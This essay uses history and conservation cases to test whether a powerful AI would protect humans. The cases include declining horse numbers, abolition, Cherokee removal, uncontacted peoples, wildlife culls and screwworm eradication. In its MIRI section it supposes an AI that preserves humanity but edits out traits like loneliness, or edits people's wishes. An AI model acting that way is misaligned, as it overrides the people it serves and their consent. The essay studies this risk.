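| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The number of animals fell by nearly nine-tenths in forty years, though nobody set out to get rid of horses. Farmers bred fewer of them, worked many of the rest until they were old, and sold others for hides, glue and pet food. Americans grew richer and safer over this period, except during the Depression, but hardly anyone proposed keeping the horse population up out of gratitude or concern.

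Some owners still needed horses for work. Ranchers used them to work cattle on rough ground, and the Amish, whose religion restricts machinery, still plough with them. But most of the remaining horses belonged to people who enjoyed riding, racing or simply having them, and numbers recovered as more Americans could afford to keep horses for pleasure. The American Horse Council estimated in 2017 that the country had about 7.2 million horses, of which only around half a million worked. The 1960 count covered only horses on farms, so the recovery was smaller than it looks.

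Mules did not recover as horses did. Breeders produced them almost entirely for work, and few people wanted them as companions. American farms had over five million mules in 1920 and now have a few hundred thousand mules and donkeys combined. The contrast supports the distinction between a change in people's dependence on animals and a change in their values. Neither animal benefited from no longer being needed for work, and horses did better afterwards because people already liked them.

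*But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from the same companion site to the MIRI researchers' book, takes this reasoning further, arguing that even fewer real horses would be left if artificial ones were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. That is probably right about people who want what a horse provides, but less likely to be right about a girl who loves her own pony. The page acknowledges that some horses survived because their owners cared about them in particular.

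Affection has also led to some legal protection. In 1971 Congress protected the wild horses of the western states, which were of little use to anyone, and called them "living symbols" of the pioneer spirit. But the horses compete with cattle for grass, so in many years the government removes thousands from the range. It keeps tens of thousands in corrals and pastures at public expense. Horses on private land have less protection. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007, and dealers then sent many more horses to Mexico and Canada for slaughter.

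### Cheap substitutes for meat

Substitutes for animal products might end people's dependence on chickens and pigs, as tractors ended their dependence on horses. People who vote against cages but buy cheap pork may care about pigs, but not enough to pay the difference in price. If a substitute tasted as good and cost no more, even weak concern for the animals would be enough to make people choose it.

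Sales of plant-based meat have been disappointing so far. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, estimates that American shops sold about $1.4 billion of it in 2021 and about $1.2 billion in 2024, even though food prices rose a good deal in between. That is around 1 per cent of retail meat sales. Plant-based milk has done much better, with about 15 per cent of retail milk sales, though many buyers choose it because they can't digest lactose or prefer the taste.

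These figures are not a fair test of the argument, since plant-based meat usually costs more than meat and many people find it less tasty. Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk ran a fairer test in 2020, when they asked American consumers to choose between kinds of burger at various prices. They estimated that, at equal prices, 72 per cent of those who bought anything would choose ordinary beef. The choices were hypothetical, and a better product might attract more buyers. But if price were all that kept people from acting on concern for cattle, more of them should have chosen an alternative to beef.

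Producers can also use politics to protect conventional meat from competition. In 2023, American regulators allowed companies to sell chicken grown from cells. By 2025, several states, beginning with Florida, had banned meat made this way.

Good substitutes for meat might make it easier to outlaw cages or even slaughter, as substitutes for whale oil did with whaling. But farmers breed modern meat chickens because people eat them. Without that demand, farmers would stop breeding them, as they did with mules, rather than keep billions of them in good conditions. Anyone who thinks these chickens' lives are miserable would consider this a great improvement, but it is not what people hope for when they compare humanity to a protected species.

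### Pets, pests and livestock

People treat European rabbits in such different ways that the species helps to separate the reasons people protect some animals and exploit others. Children keep rabbits as pets. European farmers raise them in cages for meat, and the European Commission has set no date for ending the use of cages. Australian farmers poison them because they strip pastures bare. In Spain and Portugal, where wild rabbits have become scarce, conservationists try to restore them, partly because the rare Iberian lynx depends on them for food.

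The rabbits resemble us equally in every case, and people have similar power over all of them. The cases differ in whether people profit from the animal's body, how much damage it does, and whether people know it as an individual. The same pattern appears across species. Pigs are at least as clever as many of the dogs that people pamper, and a sow looks no less like us than a whale does. Usefulness seems to matter most, although it can benefit an animal when people want its company. How much people must give up comes next, since they have mostly protected wild animals where this took little from them, and have been slow to pay even a fraction of a cent to protect a hen.

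Whether people see animals suffer also affects how much they protect them. Several American states have made it a crime to film secretly inside farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws. Farm groups probably wanted the laws because they expected the footage to put customers off.

How people use an animal may partly determine how much they think it resembles them. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to animals they thought of as food. In one experiment, meat-eaters rated the mental abilities of a cow or sheep lower after reading that it would be slaughtered than after reading that it would live in a field. The researchers think people do this to feel better about eating meat. If so, needing a weaker party can make people care less about it, and more power to exploit it won't necessarily make them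 more sympathetic.

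## Weaker peoples under stronger states

The way strong states have treated weaker peoples may be a better guide to how a powerful AI would treat humans than nature reserves or farms, because people, unlike animals, can argue, go to court and tell newspapers what they want. It should also be an easier test for the argument to pass, because both sides were human and could learn each other's languages.

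### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In the 1790s Britain was the leading naval power and the leading slave trader. Its ships carried just over half of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805 its colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. But Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies. British governments spent about sixty years pressing other countries to give up the trade, through treaties, bribes and naval force.

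Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive moral effort abroad in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year between 1808 and 1867. For comparison, rich countries' aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 per cent of their income between 1975 and 1996.

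Very little of the British figure was government spending. Patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and compensation for slave owners cost 0.09 per cent. About three-quarters of the total is business that British merchants and shippers lost, including the slave trade itself, and higher sugar prices account for much of the rest. The figure is therefore mainly an estimate of opportunity cost, and it depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept for sixty years, which nobody can know. The separate items also add up to 1.95 per cent, although the printed total is 1.78. But even if Kaufmann and Pape's estimate is twice the true economic cost, Britain still gave up about four times as large a share of its income as modern aid donors do. The death toll depends on who is included. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, counts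 just over 1,500 naval personnel, while Kaufmann and Pape add soldiers and officials in West Africa.

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the pressure to act came mainly from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt order of planters, aristocrats and Anglican clergy that also oppressed them at home, and they feared that God would punish England for it. They believed that Africans were God's children but had little respect for African cultures. Their concern for enslaved people was sincere, but they were willing to sacrifice so much to end slavery because of their conflict over how England was run.

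The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. They succeeded through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with other priorities adopt the activists' cause to win votes or respectability. The ruling class could then concede abolition more easily than wider voting rights. After the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, often a large enough share to decide which party governed. In 1833 campaigners sent Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

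The timing of abolition is some evidence that security matters. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the French Revolution and the war with France then frightened conservatives into resisting almost any reform. Abolition bills failed repeatedly until 1805. That year the navy destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, and Parliament banned the trade within eighteen months. Petley (2015) adds that Trafalgar and the Haitian Revolution weakened an old argument that the navy relied on seamen trained in the West Indies trade. However, the Dissenters had wanted abolition just as much before Trafalgar, and safety made other people less afraid to agree with them.

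### Other explanations for abolition

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline and no longer suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this as discredited, since British sugar production was at a record level just before abolition. Some historians still think economics played a part. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists West Indian decline and a growing belief in free labour among the proposed causes, along with resistance by enslaved people. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin points to economic factors and Gelien Matthews to revolts by enslaved people.

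Revolts made it harder to keep people enslaved and also changed opinion in Britain. After an uprising in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The attacks on the chapels outraged the voters the abolitionists most needed.

Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, offer a better-supported economic explanation than Williams's. They argue that the Industrial Revolution gave wealth and influence to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose if it ended. Using about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833, they found that places that industrialised sent more petitions against slavery. In the Parliament of 1833, 30 per cent of members with merchant interests and 15 per cent of those from the gentry had links to slave ownership, but only one manufacturer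 did. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness than other members, even in debates on other subjects.

If Figueroa and Fouka are right, British policy changed largely because power passed to people with different values, and few individuals had to become kinder as they grew richer. Attitudes to wolves in a state can change in a similar way when city people move in. On their account, the British case gives little support to the claim that power improves the values of whoever holds it.

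Even Britain's campaign against the slave trade had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from the British colonies, which made sugar cheaper for British shoppers but raised the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Shipments from West Africa soon reached more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the anti-slavery patrols employed over 14 per cent of the navy's fleet at their peak. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but made only a modest difference to the trade until Brazil outlawed it in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships. Britain was more careful with stronger countries, and backed down in disputes with the United States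 in 1841 and 1858.

Gwee and Tan also studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols, and found that members' principles explained their votes better than anything else. This is probably the best evidence in British history that a powerful country will make a sacrifice for people it doesn't need.

Britain did much less for people whose land its settlers wanted. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British colonists arrived in 1803. By the early 1830s violence and disease had killed nearly all of them, and the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most soon died. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary campaign to free the slaves, chaired an inquiry that condemned such treatment in 1837. His report came too late for the Tasmanians and did little to slow settlement elsewhere. Britain was equally powerful and secure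 in both cases, and many of the same people sympathised with the victims.

### Treaties with Native Americans

The United States at first treated Native nations with some caution because it could not easily beat them. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical alternative to wars the colonisers could not win. In 1790 Congress barred anyone from buying land from a Native nation except through a public treaty with the federal government. Two years later Thomas Jefferson wrote that an Indian war was too serious to risk over a few intruders. The government was short of money, had only a small army, and worried that Native nations might side with Britain or Spain.

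After the War of 1812, the United States had less to fear from Britain, and its settlers increasingly outnumbered the Native peoples nearby. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 agreements between the government and Native peoples from 1784 to 1911, and placed each on a scale from mild to harsh according to what it demanded. The agreements became much harsher in the 1820s, as the government's power grew. Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, but this made little difference to the terms.

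Spirling measured the wording of agreements, which shows what the government demanded but not whether it kept its promises. His result still contradicts the first premise as applied to people. As the United States became more powerful and more secure, its terms for weaker peoples got worse. One reason is that it had less motive for restraint once it no longer needed Native nations as allies and had little reason to fear them as enemies.

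### The removal of the Cherokee

The Cherokee of Georgia and neighbouring states could plead their case in nearly every way open to a weaker people. By 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. They farmed, traded with their neighbours and hired lawyers. But Georgia wanted their land, even more so after prospectors found gold there in 1828, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act* explains.

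President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for money to move the Native nations of the Southeast beyond the Mississippi. Many Americans objected. In 1829, at the urging of a missionary leader, the educator Catharine Beecher wrote *Circular Addressed to Benevolent Ladies of the United States*, which asked women to petition Congress. The circular helped start the first national petition campaign by American women, who could not vote.

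The campaign against the Indian Removal Act nearly succeeded. In 1830 the Senate passed the Act by 28 votes to 19 and the House by 102 to 97, although some accounts give 101 to 97. We're History's *The 3/5ths Clause and Indian Removal* reports that House members from slave states voted 61 to 15 in favour, and those from free states 82 to 41 against. The slave states had extra seats because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their enslaved population, none of whom could vote. Because the margin was only five votes, those seats probably decided the result.

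Southerners accused northerners of hypocrisy, since the North had already displaced most of its own Native peoples. The charge was fair, and it also suggests that northerners were free to sympathise because they had little to lose. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, stress how much the bill depended on Jackson's persistent pressure. They also found that a member's general ideology predicted the House vote better than party or region did.

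The Cherokee went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1831 that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and could not sue Georgia as a foreign country could. In 1832 it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the second ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the territory. Thousands of others protested, but the Senate approved it with a bare two-thirds majority. In 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 people west to what is now Oklahoma. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

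Jackson called removal a "benevolent policy" and promised that it would save the Native nations from destruction. He may have believed it, so a powerful party's promise to protect a weaker one is not much of a safeguard, even if it is sincere.

Events elsewhere in the country show how much the value of the land mattered. In the late 1830s, officials also urged Native communities in Michigan to go west. Most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 went. By 1850 about 6,000 still lived in Michigan, on reservations or on land they had bought with money they received for territory they had given up. They were probably able to stay because fewer settlers wanted their colder, poorer land. In California, more than 100 Native nations signed treaties in 1851, agreeing to give up about 66 million acres and keep about 8 million. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties and kept them secret. Senator John Weller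 explained that some of the proposed reservations contained gold, and that even the whole army could not keep miners out.

Some of the old treaty promises later regained legal force. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, though most of the land had long since passed to other owners. The United States, now rich and secure, has thus become more willing to honour its treaties, at least where it can do so without giving much land back.

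### Peoples who refuse contact

Some peoples want a powerful state to leave them alone. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries who avoid outsiders. About 95 per cent of them live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. Survival International campaigns for these peoples, and its count is generous. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, has listed a similar number of reports in the country but confirmed only about thirty groups.

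For most of the twentieth century, Brazil tried to make contact with isolated Indigenous peoples. Government scouts hung machetes and cooking pots in the forest and waited for people to take them. The government wanted partly to protect these peoples from armed settlers and partly to clear the way for roads and farms. Contact was often deadly, because people in isolation had no immunity to influenza or measles. The Panará, who numbered several hundred, met government agents in 1973 while the army was building a highway through their land. Two years later FUNAI, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, moved the 79 survivors to a reserve.

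By the 1980s some of the scouts had concluded that they were killing the people they meant to save. In 1987 Sydney Possuelo and several colleagues persuaded FUNAI to stop seeking contact except in emergencies. Its staff now look for abandoned shelters and gardens, watch from the air, and close the land to outsiders without approaching the people who live there. Brazil had recently returned to civilian rule, and Indigenous leaders lobbied the assembly writing its new constitution. That constitution, adopted in 1988, recognised Indigenous peoples' right to the lands they traditionally occupy.

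The policy depends heavily on who governs. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, refused to create any new Indigenous reserves, and illegal gold mining spread quickly in the territory of the Yanomami, some of whom live in isolation. His successor sent police and soldiers to drive the miners out. Protection came too late for some peoples. In August 2022 FUNAI staff found the body of a man who had lived alone in the state of Rondônia for at least 26 years. The government had set aside about 8,000 hectares for him, but settlers had apparently already killed everyone else in his group.

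India's policy on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, has a similar origin. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to the colonial capital, Port Blair. They all fell ill and the couple died, so Portman sent the children home with presents. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, and about fifty remain.

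A 1956 regulation closed North Sentinel to outsiders, but from 1967 Indian officials and anthropologists occasionally visited with coconuts and other gifts. They ended these trips in the 1990s. India now forbids anyone to land on the island or come within several kilometres of it. The islanders, who may number around a hundred, also defend it themselves. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and the authorities abandoned their attempt to recover the missionary's body. In March 2025 Indian police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a can of cola on the beach.

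India gives up very little by leaving North Sentinel alone, since the island is small and has no harbour. On Great Nicobar, which lies several hundred kilometres to the south beside a major shipping lane, it plans a large port as part of a project that Survival International fears could wipe out the mostly uncontacted Shompen. The government says it will not displace them. India has the same laws on tribal peoples for both islands, but it is more flexible about Great Nicobar, where it has more to gain.

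Loggers threaten nearly 65 per cent of the groups in Survival International's survey, miners more than 40 per cent, drug traffickers more than 30 per cent and agribusiness more than 20 per cent. At least 38 groups, 28 of them in Brazil, face government-backed projects such as roads, dams and railways. The organisation warns that almost half of all the groups could disappear within ten years, which is its campaigners' judgement of what will happen if present threats continue. It also reports that disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon.

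Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say governments neglect these peoples because they don't vote and because companies want what is on their land. Uncontacted groups depend on others, often neighbours who share their language, to speak for them. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, an estimated 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact in a forest that companies are mining for nickel. After their relatives and foreign campaigners publicised their situation, one of the project's major partners withdrew, but the mining has continued.

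### When stronger states protected weaker peoples

The table compares some of these cases. The entries are rough, and "sympathisers" means people within the stronger state.

| Weaker people | Did the stronger side want their land or labour? | Sympathisers | Could they impose costs? | Did the stronger side feel safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africans in the slave trade, after 1807 | Yes, but few British voters profited | Many, and they could swing elections | Some, through revolts | Mostly | Costly protection |
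| Native nations around 1790 | Yes | Few | Yes, through war and alliances | No | Treaties on milder terms |
| Cherokee in the 1830s | Yes | Many, but narrowly outvoted | Very few | Yes | Expulsion |
| North Sentinel islanders today | No | Some | Some, to those who land | Yes | Left alone |
| Shompen today | Yes, for a port | Some, with little influence | No | Yes | Port going ahead |

The most important factor seems to be how much the stronger side wanted what the weaker side had. Britain, the United States and India each treated one people well or tolerably and another badly within a few decades, and in each case the people who fared worse had the more desirable land. The abolition of slavery is a partial exception, because the planters badly wanted to keep their labourers. But the planters were a small group, and the voters who overruled them each lost only a little.

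Sympathisers made a difference when politicians needed their votes. Opponents of Cherokee removal were about as outraged as the British abolitionists and came within a few votes of winning, but many of them were women who could not vote, and they faced a popular president and a whole region that wanted the land. The Cherokee could explain what they wanted in excellent English, but this did not prevent their removal. Being able to speak for themselves helped weaker peoples mainly by winning them powerful allies.

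Security had opposite effects, making British conservatives less afraid of reform but American leaders less afraid of the people they were displacing. The experiments on power similarly found that people with less to fear acted more freely on what they already wanted.

An obvious objection is that anyone can make a point about history by choosing the right examples. Kaufmann and Pape picked Britain because it was the most extreme case of costly protection, and they found no other that clearly met their definition. If they are right, such sacrifices are very rare, and a fair sample of dealings between strong and weak peoples would look worse than the table. Comparing two peoples under the same government helps a little, because it holds power and security roughly constant, but the choice of pairs can still bias the result.

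Spirling's study avoids this problem within one country, since he set out to include every agreement over more than a century instead of picking famous ones. But it covers only peoples who were strong or lucky enough to be offered an agreement. Settlers and soldiers destroyed some communities without negotiating, so the full record is probably harsher than the treaty record.

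## What conservation gives to those conserved

The argument's fourth premise is that the kind of protection wild nature receives would be good for whoever received it. India's policy of leaving North Sentinel alone has served the islanders fairly well, but most conservation interferes far more. Conservationists usually try to preserve a species or a landscape, and they often kill, confine or move individuals to do it.

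### Species before individuals

In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. Barred owls spread to the Pacific coast from the east during the twentieth century, and they push the rarer northern spotted owl out of its forests. In a field experiment published in 2021, David Wiens and colleagues found that spotted owls declined by 12.1 per cent a year where barred owls were left alone, fast enough to halve a population in under six years, but by only 0.2 per cent a year where the researchers shot barred owls. A barred owl presumably loses as much by dying as a spotted owl does, but barred owls are far more numerous.

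Managers also kill members of the species they protect. Between 1967 and 1994 the staff of South Africa's Kruger National Park shot more than 14,000 elephants to keep the population at around 7,000 and stop it from stripping the park of trees. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had plenty of animals with similar genes. Other zoos had offered to take him. Killing him made sense by the programme's standards, because keeping him would have taken a place from a giraffe with rarer genes.

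Captive breeding can serve a species very well. Biologists caught the last wild California condor in 1987, when only 27 birds were left. There are now more than 500, and over half of them fly free, though staff still recapture them to test for lead poisoning. A louse that lived only on California condors seems to have died out when keepers treated the captive birds for parasites. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the louse as an example of how conservationists commonly rid endangered animals of parasites that can't live anywhere else.

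Captivity can benefit animals. Morgane Tidière and colleagues (2016) compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species and found that 84 per cent of the species lived longer in zoos, where they have food, vets and no predators. But Ros Clubb and colleagues (2008) found that female African elephants born in zoos lived for a median of 17 years, compared with 56 years for females that died of natural causes in a Kenyan park.

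### Parks and the people who lived in them

A government that wants to conserve land may protect the people living on it or remove them. Both happened in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The British administration of what is now Botswana created the reserve in 1961, partly so that the San who lived there could keep hunting and gathering. In 1997 and 2002 Botswana's government moved most of them out. It argued, among other things, that they no longer lived in the way the reserve was meant to protect, because they now kept livestock and hunted with guns, horses and vehicles. In 2006 the High Court ruled the removal unlawful.

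The government's argument shows a risk of being conserved. A protector who values people for their traditional way of life may stop protecting them when they change, even if they want the change.

In 1969 South Africa's apartheid government forced about 3,000 Makuleke people off their land and added it to Kruger National Park. They won back title to about 24,000 hectares in 1998, on condition that they keep using the land for conservation and not farm or mine it. The Makuleke have since earned money from tourist lodges there.

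### Where the money goes

Benoit Guénard, Alice Hughes and colleagues (2025) added up the funding for more than 14,000 species conservation projects between 1992 and 2016. Vertebrates received 82.9 per cent of the nearly two billion dollars. Plants and invertebrates, which make up most known species, received 6.6 per cent each. Fungi and algae together received less than 0.2 per cent. Large species make up about a third of threatened mammals but received 86 per cent of the funding for mammals. About 29 per cent of all funding went to species that were not threatened.

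Another reason, besides looks, is that biologists know much less about snails and fungi, so it is harder to design projects for them. In the United States, about half of federal and state spending on endangered species in 2020 went to salmon and steelhead trout, which are good to eat and whose rivers are heavily dammed, while the Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100. Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996) found that larger American species received more money, and that those in greater danger received, if anything, less.

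Money for an attractive species can also help other species in its habitat. China's panda reserves shelter many birds and mammals found nowhere else. But Sheng Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that since the 1960s leopards had disappeared from 81 per cent of the reserves studied in the panda's range, and wolves from 77 per cent. Those animals needed more space and more protection from hunters than the panda did.

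### MIRI's argument about altered humans

The MIRI researchers use this selectiveness to argue that even an AI with a humanlike urge to conserve would probably treat people badly. Their main objection is that an AI's desires would be too strange to include such an urge, but for this argument, on If Anyone Builds It, they suppose that it has one.

1. Humans often sacrifice nature to other goals. Perhaps this is only because they lack the technology to have both, so it should not count against the analogy.
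2. Even where humans can afford to preserve nature, they prefer the parts that appeal to their other tastes. They campaign for pandas, while few people notice the loss of a giant earwig or a gastric-brooding frog.
3. Some of nature is horrible to them. Jewel wasps, botflies and screwworm flies have larvae that feed on living animals.
4. If humans could do anything they liked, they would probably not keep such parasites exactly as they are. They might make the larvae numb their victims, or make the insects lay their eggs in plants.
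5. An AI's urge to preserve would likewise be mixed with its other desires, some of which might make ordinary human states of mind abhorrent to it.
6. So it might preserve a version of humanity with, for example, music or loneliness removed.

A separate worry from opportunity cost is that a very rich and capable protector might interfere more than a poor one. Growing power makes things easier to alter, so an agent can remake what it keeps as well as destroy it or leave it alone.

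People can harm animals they are fond of when they have power over them. Dog breeders, for example, produced pugs, whose faces are so flat that many struggle to breathe. The dogs could not refuse, and the breeders, who did not mean to hurt them, chose flat faces because they liked the look.

The last step is the weakest. Showing that an AI's taste in humans might be selective doesn't show that it would object to something people care about. It might dislike only malaria and back pain. The MIRI researchers answer that nobody can predict which changes it would prefer, so a future in which people flourish would require building an AI that cares about human flourishing in particular.

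### Should people wipe out the screwworm?

The New World screwworm is a good test of how much people respect a species they find repulsive, because they may soon be able to eliminate it. The fly lays its eggs in wounds, and its larvae burrow into the flesh of cattle, deer, dogs and sometimes people. Untreated animals often die. During an outbreak in the Florida Keys in 2016 and 2017, screwworms killed 135 Key deer, an endangered subspecies with fewer than about a thousand left.

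The United States got rid of the fly in 1966 by releasing vast numbers of males sterilised with radiation. A wild female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring. Suppose a fertile mating produces λ daughters that survive to breed, and there are R sterile males for each wild one, all equally attractive. Only 1/(1 + R) of the females then mate successfully, and each generation is

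λ/(1 + R)

times the size of the last. If λ is 5 and R is 9, the population halves every generation. With only a fifth as many sterile flies, R is 1.8 and the population grows by nearly 80 per cent instead.

In 2026 the main sterile-fly plant, in Panama, made about 100 million flies a week, while experts thought it would take 500 million to push the screwworm back to the Colombian border (Polansek and Schlitz, 2026, *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest*). The parasite had broken through the old barrier in 2023. By October 2026 Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, and the first case of the current US outbreak had been confirmed on 3 June (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The official US count reached 128 animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November (Kite,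 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). At the end of November the fly was still spreading and sterile flies were still in short supply (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

Scientists have developed a screwworm strain that produces only males, which would roughly double the useful output of a plant. A gene drive, which passes a chosen gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, could do far more. Colossal Biosciences proposes a drive that would eliminate the fly from the United States by making females infertile. The biologist Kevin Esvelt is working on a similar drive with officials in Uruguay, where the screwworm costs about 0.1 per cent of national income. Freethink's *CRISPR could eradicate horrific parasite that’s killing cattle* warns that nobody has a proven way to stop a drive once it is released.

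Kaebnick and colleagues, a group of ethicists, biologists and social scientists, asked whether it could be right to wipe out the species completely. They list the suffering of infected animals, the danger to people and the harm to food supplies as reasons in favour. Their reasons against are whatever intrinsic value the species has and any ecological benefits, such as keeping deer numbers down. They know of no substantial environmental damage from its removal from North and Central America. Most of the group found the case for extinction compelling.

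The group was much more cautious about other pests. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but they would rather eliminate the parasite than the mosquitoes that carry it, perhaps by editing the mosquitoes so that they can't carry it. Conservationists would also like to use gene drives against rats and mice that eat rare birds on islands. The group did not think this permissible if it carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out those rodents worldwide, and knew of no one who did. On this view, people may kill every rat on an island as long as they don't endanger the species.

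This both supports and weakens MIRI's argument. People have proposed keeping the mosquito but editing it to change a habit they hate. But the proposals for the screwworm are to control or eradicate it, and hardly anyone is working on a less harmful version. People also seem to value ugly species more than the argument suggests, since rats have defenders despite being unpopular.

The analogy with humans depends on why people object to the screwworm. Kaebnick and colleagues rely mostly on the harm it does to others, and they suspect that dislike of parasites may also influence such judgments. An AI that cared about suffering might object to humans on similar grounds because of how we treat farm animals. It might then want to edit out our taste for meat, and some people would think it was right.

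Kaebnick has since had doubts about publishing the argument. In The Hastings Center's *Flesh-eating Worms Grab Attention. How Should Attention Affect Policy?* he worries that one well-justified extinction could lead politically to others that are less justified. American law already allows a committee, known as the God Squad, to override protection for endangered species. In 2026 the government used this power to waive limits on oil drilling that protected the nearly extinct Rice's whale. Kaebnick also worries that people might get carried away by pictures of infested flesh. He still thinks extinction deserves consideration, but wants slow public deliberation on each case.

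### Consent and respect for independence

One reply to MIRI is that humans, unlike screwworms, can say what they want. A person could tell an AI that she would rather keep her loneliness, and why. This would prevent mistakes by a protector that wanted to give people what they asked for, but it would help less against one that had its own idea of what was good for them, as happened with the Cherokee. An AI able to edit people's feelings could presumably edit their wishes too, so the altered humans' approval would prove little.

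The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an attitude that might give better protection, which he calls "green" after one of the colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering. He finds the idea of casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber repugnant, because it seems to lack respect for something that exists in its own right. The tree's usefulness and other people's pleasure in it don't explain his reaction, and he doubts that the tree is conscious. He adds that people take joy in what they have not mastered; love, for instance, needs another person who can surprise you.

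Carlsmith also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even if we could replace it with something better. An AI with that attitude would have a reason to leave humans unimproved. But Carlsmith doubts that this attitude can be made both coherent and convincing. He admits that his own feelings depend on a creature's size, age and charisma, and the same biases determine where conservation money goes. Respecting nature as it is can also mean accepting a great deal of suffering.

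Some conservation law does respect independence. The American Wilderness Act protects places where life is "untrammeled by man", and the managers of these places are supposed to interfere as little as possible, but they find this hard. On Isle Royale, a wilderness island in Lake Superior, the National Park Service watched the wolves decline from 50 in 1980 to two, then brought in 19 more starting in 2018 because moose were overrunning the island.

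Dutch managers intervened sooner at the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve near Amsterdam where they had let cattle, horses and deer live without feeding them. In the winter of 2017–18 about 3,000 animals died, and rangers shot most of them before they could starve. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and the province decided to limit the herds. Because the animals couldn't leave the reserve, they had little of the independence that might have made up for the hunger.

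Weaker parties have gained more self-rule where they were human. In 2014 New Zealand ended the national park at Te Urewera, the homeland of the Tūhoe people, and made the land a legal person with a board on which Tūhoe now hold most seats. Tūhoe got this say after more than a century of protest and a legal settlement, and conservationists' respect for wild nature had little to do with it. Kaebnick and colleagues also want local people, especially Indigenous peoples, to have the main say over releasing modified organisms on their land. They are less sure when a whole species might disappear, because people elsewhere have a stake in it too.

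### From a captive remnant to a people with land

The table ranks what protection might leave a weaker party, starting with the least.

| Outcome | Closest example | What the protected party has | Is it conservation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A captive remnant that cannot breed | The last two northern white rhinos, both female | Existence, for a while | Only in a weak sense |
| A captive population that breeds | Giraffes in European zoos | Food and care, while keepers decide who breeds and who dies | Yes |
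| A free population that the protector has altered | Mosquitoes edited so that they cannot carry malaria | Freedom of movement, but a changed nature | Yes, if it still counts as the same kind |
| A managed reserve | Kruger's elephants before 1994 | Daily freedom within limits, and the risk of a cull | Yes |
| Land that the protector leaves alone | North Sentinel | Its own way of life, while the policy lasts | Yes |
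| Self-government on land it owns | The Makuleke, in part | The power to change and to refuse | Not by itself |

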